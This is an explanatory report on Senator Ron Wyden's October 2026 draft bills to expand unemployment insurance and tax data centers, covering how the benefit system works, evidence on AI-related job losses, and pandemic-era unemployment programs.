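# Senator Ron Wyden's October 2026 proposals to expand unemployment insurance against AI job losses

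## The October 2026 drafts and how unemployment insurance works

Unemployment insurance is the joint federal and state system in the United States that pays weekly benefits to eligible people who lose their jobs. On October 23, 2026, Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released two draft bills that respond to the prospect of job losses from artificial intelligence. The draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (the workers bill) would raise benefits, cover more people, extend payments when unemployment is high, and pay workers displaced by AI while they retrain. The data center tax draft would put an excise tax (a tax on one particular good or activity) on companies that operate data centers and take away several of their current tax breaks.

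The Senate Finance Committee handles both federal tax law and unemployment insurance. Wyden is its ranking member, meaning he leads the committee's minority-party members, so he can publish drafts but cannot schedule a vote on them.

*Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the Senate Finance Committee press release that accompanied the texts, lists three other Democrats as co-sponsors of the workers bill: Chuck Schumer of New York, who leads the Senate Democrats, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. Three organizations endorsed the bill: the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for low-paid and unemployed workers; the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for direct cash support; and Employ America, which argues for policies that keep employment high. The release lists no co-sponsors or endorsers for the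 data center tax draft, which grew out of a white paper Wyden published in the summer. Wyden presents the excise tax as a way to fund help for workers, but the two texts are separate, and Congress could pass either one alone.

The workers bill has five titles, or main parts.

| Title | Subject |
|---|---|
| I. Modernization of regular unemployment compensation (19 sections) | Minimum size and length for the benefits states pay at any time, and wider eligibility |
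| II. Modernization of extended benefits (10 sections) | Further weeks of payment that switch on when unemployment in a state is high |
| III. Transition wages for retraining (2 sections) | Income support for people displaced by AI who enter education or retraining, and a scholarship pilot |
| IV. Jobseeker allowance (1 section) | A payment for people whom unemployment insurance leaves out, including gig workers |
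| V. Tax fairness for displaced workers (1 section) | How unemployment benefits count toward the earned income credit, a tax credit for low-paid workers |

As the committee describes the bill, only the transition wages in title III are specific to AI, and the rest would help people who lose work for any reason. The number of sections doesn't indicate the cost, since even two sections can involve a great deal of spending.

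### A draft with sponsors

News reports left it unclear whether Wyden had formally introduced the workers bill. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that he was introducing a bill that Friday. Newsweek's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in its opening sentence that Senate Democrats had "introduced legislation", but near the end described the proposals as "currently draft legislation".

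In its release, the committee called the workers bill "new draft legislation" and linked to "draft legislative text". The committee itself never used the word "introduced" for the bill. The choice looks deliberate, because it titled its announcement of Wyden's earlier version *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

The confusion probably comes from the bill's text. Its first page says that Wyden and the three co-sponsors introduced "the following bill", which was "read twice and referred to the Committee on", followed by a blank. Drafters add this standard wording before a bill is filed, so it doesn't show whether the bill was introduced. The copy of Wyden's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) on Bennet's website has the same wording and blanks, and the official print shows that bill was later introduced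 as S. 2312 on July 16, 2025. The space for a number on the workers bill is empty, which indicates that Wyden released a draft with sponsors, not an introduced bill.

This makes little practical difference. A senator can introduce a bill without anyone's permission, and most introduced bills never reach a vote. Any bill introduced in the 119th Congress lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so Wyden would have to introduce the proposal in the next Congress either way.

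### Wyden's reasons

Wyden presents the proposals as preparation and does not claim that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. "Americans feel the looming fear of AI job losses," he said in the release, adding that Congress has a responsibility to help the country get ready. He called the existing support for people who lose their jobs "brittle and out of date" and wanted it updated "before the next economic crisis". He described the proposals as a first step and said other policy changes were still needed.

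Blake cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which nearly 80 percent of Americans rated protecting workers in the age of AI as extremely or very important. The poll measures public concern but doesn't show how AI is affecting jobs.

In *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, NELP concedes that widespread losses from AI have yet to appear but argues for acting anyway, because bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements to the system since 1980. A longer NELP brief, *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026), draws on the group's experience of spring 2020, when new benefit claims rose from 211,000 a week, roughly the level of 2026, to 6.6 million. The previous one-week record, from October 1982, was 695,000. NELP writes that by the time claims surged in 2020, it was too late to consider sweeping reform.

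The comparison with the pandemic, which closed workplaces within weeks, holds only if AI job losses arrive suddenly. Software could instead displace people over years, one occupation at a time, which would give Congress time to respond. But gradual losses might never cause enough alarm to force Congress to act, and that is an argument for Wyden's approach that does not depend on the pandemic comparison.

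Most of the reform is older than the AI argument for it. The October 2023 version would have raised base benefits, narrowed the differences among states, created a permanent benefit for self-employed workers and tied extra weeks of benefits to economic conditions. In its 2023 announcement, the committee justified these changes by what "the past few years" had revealed about a broken system. When the senators reintroduced the bill in 2025, Senator Michael Bennet's office issued a release that cited a future recession and workers struggling with "a patchwork of outdated state systems". The 2026 draft builds on that bill, and its most visible addition is transition wages.

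It is partly fair to say that Wyden has put a new label on an old bill, but this is a weak objection to the contents. Unemployment insurance pays according to how a job ended and what the worker had earned. A claims clerk whose employer bought software and a machinist whose plant lost orders file the same claim, and a larger weekly check helps both. Only title III depends on whether workers displaced by AI also need separate help.

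### Who pays and who decides

Congress set up unemployment insurance through the Social Security Act of 1935 and left each state to run its own program within federal limits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that the insurance replaces part of the wages of people who lose work through no choice of their own, and steadies the economy in a downturn by giving money to people who will spend it. NELP, an advocacy group, estimates that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. The effect should be largest in a deep recession, when idle workers and businesses can meet the extra demand.

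Employers pay nearly all of the tax that funds unemployment insurance. They owe one payroll tax to the state and another to the federal government. Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania also collect a contribution from workers.

The state tax pays for regular benefits, the weekly payments that are available whatever the condition of the economy. Each state sets its own rates and charges more to employers whose former workers have drawn a lot of benefits. Each state also chooses how much of a worker's annual pay to tax, subject to a federal minimum of $7,000. In 2025, 28 jurisdictions tied that amount to average wages or to the balance in the state's fund, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Elsewhere, it stays the same until the legislature changes it.

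The federal unemployment tax mostly pays for administering unemployment insurance. According to Ballotpedia's *Federal unemployment tax*, the revenue goes first to an account for administration. Any surplus goes to a second account, which pays the federal half of extended benefits, the additional weeks of benefits available when a state's unemployment is high. Any surplus there goes to a third account, which lends to states that have run out of money for benefits.

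State legislatures decide how much a person must have earned to qualify, how large the weekly payment is and how many weeks it lasts. Federal law sets conditions on those choices but mostly doesn't set dollar amounts, which the workers bill would change.

### From layoff to first payment

For example, a bookkeeper who earned $1,000 a week and lost the job in early November 2026 would apply online or by phone to the unemployment agency in the state where they worked.

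The agency first checks a person's earnings during the base period, which determine whether the person qualifies and for how much. In most states, the base period is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim filed in November 2026, it runs from July 2025 through June 2026, so the bookkeeper's earnings after June don't count. Someone who started a first job in July 2026 would have no countable earnings under this rule, though many states have an alternative base period for such cases.

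The agency uses the same earnings to calculate the weekly benefit amount, which is what a claimant receives for a full week without work. One common formula divides the earnings from the highest-earning quarter by 26. The bookkeeper earned $13,000 in a full quarter of 13 weeks, so the formula gives $500 a week. This is half of the bookkeeper's former weekly pay, a share called the replacement rate. Every state also caps the weekly amount, which can reduce the replacement rate to far below half.

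Next the agency asks the former employer why the job ended. A layoff for lack of work qualifies. Quitting without good cause under state law usually does not, and neither does being fired for misconduct. The employer has a reason to contest a doubtful claim, since benefits paid to former staff can raise its state tax rate. Either side can appeal the agency's decision.

Many states don't pay approved claimants for their first eligible week, known as the waiting week. The workers bill would abolish this rule. After that week, the bookkeeper reports to the agency every week or two, confirming that they are able to work, available for work and looking for it, and declaring any earnings. The agency pays for each week it finds eligible. Payments stop when the bookkeeper finds a job or has used up the weeks allowed.

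In an ordinary week, between 1.5 and 2 million people claim benefits, according to PRIA, a website that summarizes federal policy. Many more people are out of work, because many never qualify and some who would qualify never apply. Equitable Growth cites difficult paperwork as well as the eligibility rules, and notes that claims in 2026 have not risen along with the unemployment rate. Part of the reason is probably that people looking for a first job count as unemployed but have no past earnings to claim on. A low number of claims is therefore poor evidence that few people are losing work or failing to find it.

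### One layoff, different states

Whether the bookkeeper receives $500 a week depends on the state where they worked. State caps on weekly benefits range from $235 to more than $1,000, according to PRIA. In the state with the lowest cap, the bookkeeper would receive $235, less than a quarter of their previous wage instead of half.

States also differ in how long they pay benefits. Most pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. Florida, North Carolina, Georgia, Alabama and Kentucky stop at 12 to 14 weeks, according to the news site Latina Lista (2026), and Arkansas, Kansas, Iowa and Oklahoma stop at about 16. Several of these states allow more weeks when unemployment rises. A claimant who receives $500 a week and is out of work for half a year would collect $6,000 in a state that stops at 12 weeks and $13,000 in a state that pays for 26.

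Title I is aimed mainly at these gaps. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and would set a federal minimum for the weekly amount.

### How Washington makes states comply

Congress uses the federal unemployment tax to encourage states to pass benefits laws, because it cannot order their legislatures to do so.

The tax is 6 percent of the first $7,000 that an employer pays each worker in a year, or $420. An employer in a state whose law meets federal requirements can take a credit of up to 5.4 percent, or $378. With the full credit, the employer pays 0.6 percent, or $42 per worker.

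The credit has two parts, a normal credit and an additional credit, according to PRIA's *Labor Secretary Certifies States' Unemployment Setup for 2025 Taxes*. The normal credit covers the state unemployment tax an employer paid. The additional credit makes up the difference for an employer whose state rate is below 5.4 percent. Without it, a company with few layoffs and a state rate of 1 percent would have to pay the federal government what it saved in state tax.

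Employers can claim the credit only if the Secretary of Labor certifies their state. Section 3304(a) of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax law, lists what a state's unemployment law must contain, and once a year the Secretary certifies to the Treasury which states meet those requirements. FR Tracker's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* reproduces the notice for 2025, which is a short formality because states take the risk of losing certification seriously.

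If the Secretary refused to certify a state, its employers would lose the credit and owe the full $420 per worker instead of the usual $42. In a state with four million such workers, employers would owe about $1.5 billion more a year. None of that money would pay for benefits in the state, and employers would still owe their state tax. The state would also lose the federal grants that pay for running its program.

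So businesses bear the penalty for a legislature's decision, which gives them a strong reason to press the legislature to reverse it. An Alabama company argued that this coerced the states, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Steward Machine Company v. Davis* in 1937, and the arrangement has been in use ever since.

California employers already face a milder version of the same penalty, for a different reason. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, when a state borrows from the federal fund and does not repay in time, its employers lose 0.3 percentage points of their credit at first and another 0.3 points for each further year. California's employers lost 1.2 points for 2025. *California and Virgin Islands May Face Credit Reduction for 2026* (Coniglio, 2026) projected a loss of 1.5 points for 2026, with a possible additional charge raising it to 5.3 points unless the state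 obtained a waiver. The department was due to decide after November 10.

| Employer's situation | Effective federal rate | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 0.6% | $42 |
| California, 2025 | 1.8% | $126 |
| California, 2026, without the additional charge | 2.1% | $147 |
| California, 2026, with the additional charge | 5.9% | $413 |
| State law fails federal requirements | 6.0% | $420 |

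The workers bill relies on the threat in the last row of the table. Section 3304(a) now has 19 paragraphs, and the first five sections of title I would add eight more, beginning with the 26-week minimum. A state would have until January 1, 2028 to comply, so in practice it would have to change its law in its 2027 legislative session. If it changed its law before the deadline, the new rules would apply from the date of the change.

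The $378-per-worker penalty may not be enough to make every state comply. Past federal conditions mostly concerned how a state ran its program, but several of the new ones would be expensive, and state taxes on employers would cover the added cost of regular benefits. A legislature could therefore compare the penalty with the cost of complying. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that one worker in twenty claims benefits in a given year. If the new rules add $5,000 to the average claim, complying costs $250 per worker, which is less than the penalty. If they add $8,000, it costs $400, which is more than the penalty, though a state that refused would also lose its grants. The pressure would be greatest in the states with the lowest and shortest benefits, because they would have to increase them the most.

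Inflation weakens the penalty each year. The $7,000 wage base has not changed since 1983, according to EY, while consumer prices have more than tripled. Congress could restore the penalty's real value by raising the base, but none of the section headings in the workers bill mentions the base or the federal tax rate.

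## What is known about job losses from AI

The need for Wyden's proposals depends partly on how many people AI puts out of work. As of late 2026 there is no sign of mass layoffs, but employers have become slower to hire, especially for the office jobs where many graduates start their careers.

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, with 6.9 million people out of work, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month, though analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell slightly only because about 178,000 people left the labor force. People who don't have a job and aren't looking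 for one don't count as unemployed.

Economists disagree sharply about what these numbers mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers can't find more people. Wages don't fit that explanation well. Employers who are short of staff normally have to offer higher pay, but hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent.

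*U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026) reported that new applications for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level in decades. Few people are therefore losing jobs, but employers are also offering few new ones. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The simplest way to look for that effect is to count the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). About that many people file new unemployment claims in one ordinary week.

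Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a similar count every month, sorting the job cuts that US employers announce by the reason each employer gives. The number attributed to AI has fluctuated sharply during 2026.

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
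| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The totals are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures for May and October are from Lichtenberg, and the two later ones are from a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The 2026 figure is already more than two and a half times as high. Yet announced cuts of all kinds were 41 percent lower than in the first eleven months of 2025. Much of the drop came from government, which had made unusually deep cuts in 2025, but retail and warehouse cuts also fell by 77 percent each. If AI were causing many layoffs on top of the usual ones, the total should have fallen less.

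These counts can overstate the effect of AI because they rely on the reasons employers give for layoffs. An executive whose sales are weak may prefer to tell investors that AI is the reason. A company may also truthfully cite AI when it lays off staff to pay for the technology, even though no software does their work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing particular jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI.

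Announced job cuts are plans that can take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced more cuts that month than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most of any state, with 15,790. The company's multiyear plan therefore probably makes up a large part of November's total. Some of those jobs may be eliminated through retirements rather than layoffs.

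The counts can also be far too low. They leave out companies that freeze hiring, never advertise a vacancy or don't replace people who leave, as well as those that replace staff with software and call it restructuring. Goldman tried to account for some of these losses with a model. As of June, it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, compared with an average of about 5,000 a month in its count of announced layoffs.

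Goldman's economists see job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August they described the losses as confined to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, according to a note from late October, the losses had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. AI also creates work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can take them.

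### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records don't depend on the reasons employers give for cutting jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used anonymous records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 through June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could take over their tasks. Then they compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

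Between late 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The economists report a gap of 19 percent, meaning that employment in the exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

This doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs were fired. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across all ages.

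The most important finding for unemployment insurance is that the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more young workers left them. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A wave of layoffs would have made departures more common in the most exposed occupations.

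There is some evidence that AI is the cause. The economists used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

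Google economists blamed interest rates rather than AI for the decline among young workers, according to Fortune (2026), since the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This answers most of the objection, but their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods.

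Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, to about 9 points. Graduates tend to work in exposed occupations, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. It may also remove an effect unrelated to AI, such as the damage the pandemic did to the schooling of people now in their early twenties. The payroll data can't be used to separate these two effects.

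Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by November 2022 they had already returned to their earlier position relative to other occupations. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have ended then, yet it continued for more than three years.

It is also unclear how far the 19 percent figure applies outside the firms in the sample, which are larger than average. From 2022 to 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed young workers, while a large government survey shows only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources closely match in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap above 20 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore much better supported for white-collar industries than for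 young workers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### Unemployment claims in California

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found little effect of AI on job losses in California so far in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. They worked with the state agency that pays unemployment benefits and sorted claims by how exposed each claimant's most recent job was to AI. If AI were causing large numbers of layoffs, claims from exposed occupations should rise.

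California had seen no statewide surge in job losses from AI as of May 2026, according to UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026). "We are not seeing evidence of large-scale AI-related layoffs," Ben Hyman told TechInformed, but he saw signs of disruption in the San Francisco Bay Area, in some technology-heavy industries and among college graduates in jobs highly exposed to AI. California has an unusually large technology industry, so a national wave of AI layoffs would probably show up there early.

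The exceptions are worth watching because they concern people who lost jobs. They also match the Challenger count, in which technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November, more than any other industry and 16 percent more than a year earlier. But technology companies also lay people off for other reasons, and the California measure shows only that AI could do some of a claimant's former work, not that it replaced the claimant.

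The study that finds a 19 percent gap and the one that finds no surge in unemployment claims mostly measure different things. Hyman and colleagues count claims, and an employer that stops recruiting junior programmers doesn't generate any. If AI is mainly reducing hiring, one would expect claims to stay flat.

### How much larger the losses could become

Some forecasts predict far greater job losses than anything in the data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In June 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of how many US jobs generative AI could displace to more than 9 percent, or about 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). The headline overstates the forecast's certainty by replacing "could" with "will".

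Fifteen million lost jobs would be more than twice the number of people unemployed in November. At the rate Goldman modeled in June, 11,000 jobs a month, losing that many would take over a century. The comparison is rough because the monthly figure is a net loss, but it shows how much the forecast depends on job losses speeding up.

Job losses from AI could well speed up. Only a quarter of US workplaces used AI at the time of Goldman's December update, so whatever effect it has is yet to reach most of the economy. Adoption was also higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. A company that has just bought AI software may need another year or two to reorganize around it, and might wait for a recession to cut jobs.

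Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, argued in June 2026 that people were overstating AI's effect on employment, according to The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026). He still expected Goldman's own hiring to "contract a little" over the next three years, a mild decline for a bank with many office jobs exposed to AI.

Liya Palagashvili, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, a think tank, told a Senate subcommittee on July 29, 2026, that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She thought the figures for young workers were more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs, and said the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce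 group EmployIndy, told the same hearing that the greater long-term risk was losing the jobs in which people gain experience.

History also supports the less alarming view. Earlier technologies destroyed particular jobs, but total employment and real wages kept rising because people moved into work that the machines could not do. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will leave enough of that work. Palagashvili's point is about the evidence so far, and it would be equally true in the early years of a much larger shock.

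Congress can decide on unemployment insurance without settling this argument. Part of the cost would rise only if more people claimed benefits. But higher regular benefits would cost money even if AI displaced nobody, so they have to be worthwhile for ordinary layoffs too.

### Which losses unemployment insurance covers

The bookkeeper who earned $1,000 a week could be affected by AI in several ways, and unemployment insurance would respond differently to each.

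Suppose that many companies install bookkeeping software in the same few months and lay off their bookkeepers. A sudden wave of layoffs like this is the case closest to what unemployment insurance was built for. The bookkeepers can claim benefits because they have recent earnings and lost their jobs through no fault of their own, though state offices and funds might struggle with the number of claims.

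If the bookkeeper keeps the job until retirement and the employer doesn't look for a replacement, nobody files a claim. But a graduate who would have been hired misses out on a job without knowing it. That graduate has no earnings in the base period and so can't collect regular benefits, however generous they are. The payroll study suggests that openings are slowly disappearing in this way, which unemployment insurance wasn't designed to address. The jobseeker allowance is the part of the workers bill most relevant to people in this position.

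Slow hiring can also hurt insured workers, because anyone who is laid off has fewer openings to apply for and is more likely to run out of benefits before finding work. A longer benefit period helps these workers even if AI did not cause their layoffs.

Goldman's economists reported in October that workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs were beginning to suffer lasting harm (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Finding a new job took them about five weeks longer, and workers aged 35 and over fared worst. This is compatible with the payroll study, in which experienced workers as a group kept their jobs. Relatively few experienced workers may be displaced, but those who are have more to lose, because much of their pay reflects skills, such as bookkeeping, that new employers may not want.

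Regular benefits would give this bookkeeper some income for up to 26 weeks in most states. That would help during a search for a similar job, but if the occupation has disappeared, half a year is a short time to learn a new one. Equitable Growth argues that sweeping displacement by AI would call for policies beyond unemployment insurance. Wyden's transition wages are an attempt at such a policy. Someone would have to decide whether AI displaced a particular worker, and the problems with the layoff counts suggest that the employer's explanation may not be enough.

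## What the pandemic revealed about unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance last faced mass layoffs during the coronavirus pandemic, and Wyden based most of the workers bill on what he thought went wrong then. The system paid about $878 billion from April 2020 to September 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The payments supported millions of households, but many arrived late, and criminals stole a share whose size officials still dispute.

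### Old computers and uncovered workers

People filed more than 47.3 million applications for unemployment benefits between March and early July 2020, according to *The Fight Continues Over Paying Enhanced Jobless Benefits Beyond July* (2020), from the state-government news site Route Fifty. Some people applied more than once, so fewer people than that were out of work, but state agencies had to process every application.

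Many states processed unemployment claims on software from the 1970s and 1980s. Marketplace's *There are better ways to structure unemployment benefits* (2020) described states reportedly looking for retired programmers who knew COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Wyden called the systems "bronze age technology" at a Finance Committee hearing.

Unemployment systems struggled with rule changes as well as the volume of claims. An old system can pay the same benefit under the same rules for decades, but each change means altering code that few current employees understand. Congress changed the rules several times in 2020, which required updates to more than 50 separate systems. Nextgov/FCW's *GAO tags unemployment insurance as 'high risk'* (2022) reported that states had trouble adapting their systems to new policies for gig workers while also handling a rush of applicants.

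Late benefit payments did measurable harm. *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Farrell, Ganong and colleagues, 2020) used bank records to follow people who lost their jobs in spring 2020. Those who received their benefits spent about 10 percent more than before the pandemic, while people who faced a long delay cut their spending by about 20 percent.

Many people were ineligible for regular benefits, so better computer systems would not have helped them. Freelancers and gig workers had no employer paying the state payroll tax on their behalf, and people looking for a first job did not qualify either. In a 2022 review, GAO linked the program's design, and differences in how states run it, to declining access and unequal benefits. In 2023, after the emergency had ended, still fewer than 30 percent of unemployed workers received unemployment insurance,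 according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*.

### The emergency programs

Congress passed its main response, the CARES Act, in late March 2020. The law created three programs that the federal government paid for and the states ran.

| Program | What it paid | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | A flat supplement on top of every weekly benefit | $600 until late July 2020, then $300 from the end of December 2020 |
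| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Weekly benefits for the self-employed and others outside the regular system | Congress added weeks twice and, in December 2020, tighter proof of identity and past work |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | More weeks for people who had used up regular benefits | 13 weeks at first, eventually 53 |

All three ended in early September 2021, and earlier in some states. In December 2020, Congress added a smaller fourth program that paid an extra $100 a week to people who had earned both wages and self-employment income.

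The supplement was irregular. In most states the last $600 payment covered the week ending July 25, 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2020). Congress couldn't agree on a replacement, so on August 8 President Trump authorized a temporary one, Lost Wages Assistance, using money set aside for disasters. It generally added $300 a week for up to six weeks. After that, claimants had no supplement until the end of December. The pandemic had not eased when the payments lapsed, and Wyden's later insistence on automatic rules comes largely from this episode.

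Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was the bigger change. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) explains that the program covered people, such as independent contractors, who did not qualify for regular benefits and could not work because of COVID-19. States had never insured most of these people and had no payroll records for them. At first, applicants largely certified their own eligibility.

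### Why everyone got the same $600

Senate Democrats had first asked for benefits equal to each worker's full former pay. At the time, state benefits replaced about 40 percent of wages on average, according to The New Republic. Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia objected that the states' computers could not calculate a separate supplement for every claimant.

Wyden said Democrats had answered with "a simple solution", an extra $600 a week for everyone (Senate Finance Committee, July 1, 2020). Heidi Shierholz, policy director of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, explained to Law360 that $600, added to state benefits, would make the average American worker whole (*Scalia Favors Republican Plan To End $600 Extra Jobless Pay*).

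Few workers earn exactly the average wage, though. The table uses a hypothetical state where unemployment benefits replace half of a worker's former pay, up to $600 a week.

| Former weekly pay | State benefit | Total with $600 | Share of former pay | Total with $300 | Share of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $850 | 170% | $550 | 110% |
| $1,000 | $500 | $1,100 | 110% | $800 | 80% |
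| $2,000 | $600 | $1,200 | 60% | $900 | 45% |

The real distribution was similar. In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated that 76 percent of workers eligible for regular benefits could collect more than they had earned. The median worker's benefits came to 145 percent of lost pay. Marketplace noted that the supplement raised the average benefit in Mississippi from $213 to $813.

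Wyden was directly involved in the choice. He was the senior Democrat on the committee responsible for the program, and in August he told the Senate that he and Senator Debbie Stabenow had spent "days and days" listening to Scalia resist anything beyond business as usual, according to the Congressional Record (2020). According to The New Republic, Schumer led the original push for full pay. Democrats settled for the flat sum because it was the option the states could deliver.

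By July the parties had switched positions, and Republicans wanted to replace the $600 with a formula that would raise benefits to 70 percent of former wages. State officials told Bloomberg Law, in *State Unemployment Officials Unite Against Wage-Replacement Plan*, that this was unworkable, and one called a short flat payment followed by a percentage the "dumbest idea ever". The official explained that agencies know what employers report to them but have no access to a freelancer's tax return. Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee warned Scalia that reprogramming state systems would also take trained staff away from the backlog of unpaid claims. Wyden blocked a short-term Republican extension on the Senate floor, arguing that states lacked the time to reprogram without a lapse in benefits, according to the Congressional Record.

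Both sides reversed their positions, but not necessarily out of opportunism, because the technical obstacle was real in both March and July. Republicans were also right that it was strange for an insurance program to pay most claimants more than their old wages. Better computers would have made that unnecessary.

Wyden and Schumer proposed to keep the $600 in each state until its unemployment rate fell below 11 percent, then reduce it by $100 for each further percentage point drop until the rate reached 6 percent, Route Fifty reported. Congress did not pass the proposal. The extended benefits in Wyden's later bills are based on the same principle, rising and falling with the unemployment rate instead of ending on a set date.

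### Effects on spending and job search

Employers complained in 2020 and 2021 that generous benefits kept people from working. Economists could test this claim unusually well because Congress abruptly cut off the supplement in July 2020 and restored it at half the size five months later.

*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2024) used both changes to study claimants through the bank records of JPMorgan Chase customers. The flat sum was worth proportionally far more to low-paid claimants than to well-paid ones. If the money discouraged work, job-finding should therefore have changed most among people whose benefits had changed most relative to their old pay. The paper found a small effect on job-finding and a large one on spending.

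The result fits the conditions of mid-2020. Many workplaces were closed, and many claimants were waiting for their old employers to call them back, so there were few jobs they could have turned down because of higher benefits. Claimants also knew the supplement was temporary, so they had little reason to refuse a steady job for a few more months of benefits. Neither condition would hold for a permanent increase in ordinary times, so the study is weaker evidence about the higher regular benefits in the workers bill than about another emergency supplement.

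Summer 2021 was a harder test because employers were hiring again. About half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, withdrew from at least some of the federal programs before September. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) compared people in states that ended the programs in June with people in states that kept them. All of them had been out of work and on benefits in late April.

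By early August, the share still receiving benefits was 35 percentage points lower in the states that had withdrawn, and the share with a job was 4.4 points higher. So for every eight people who lost benefits because of the withdrawal, about one more person was working. Average benefits had fallen by $278 a week and earnings had risen by $14. People cut their spending by $145 a week, about half the benefits they lost.

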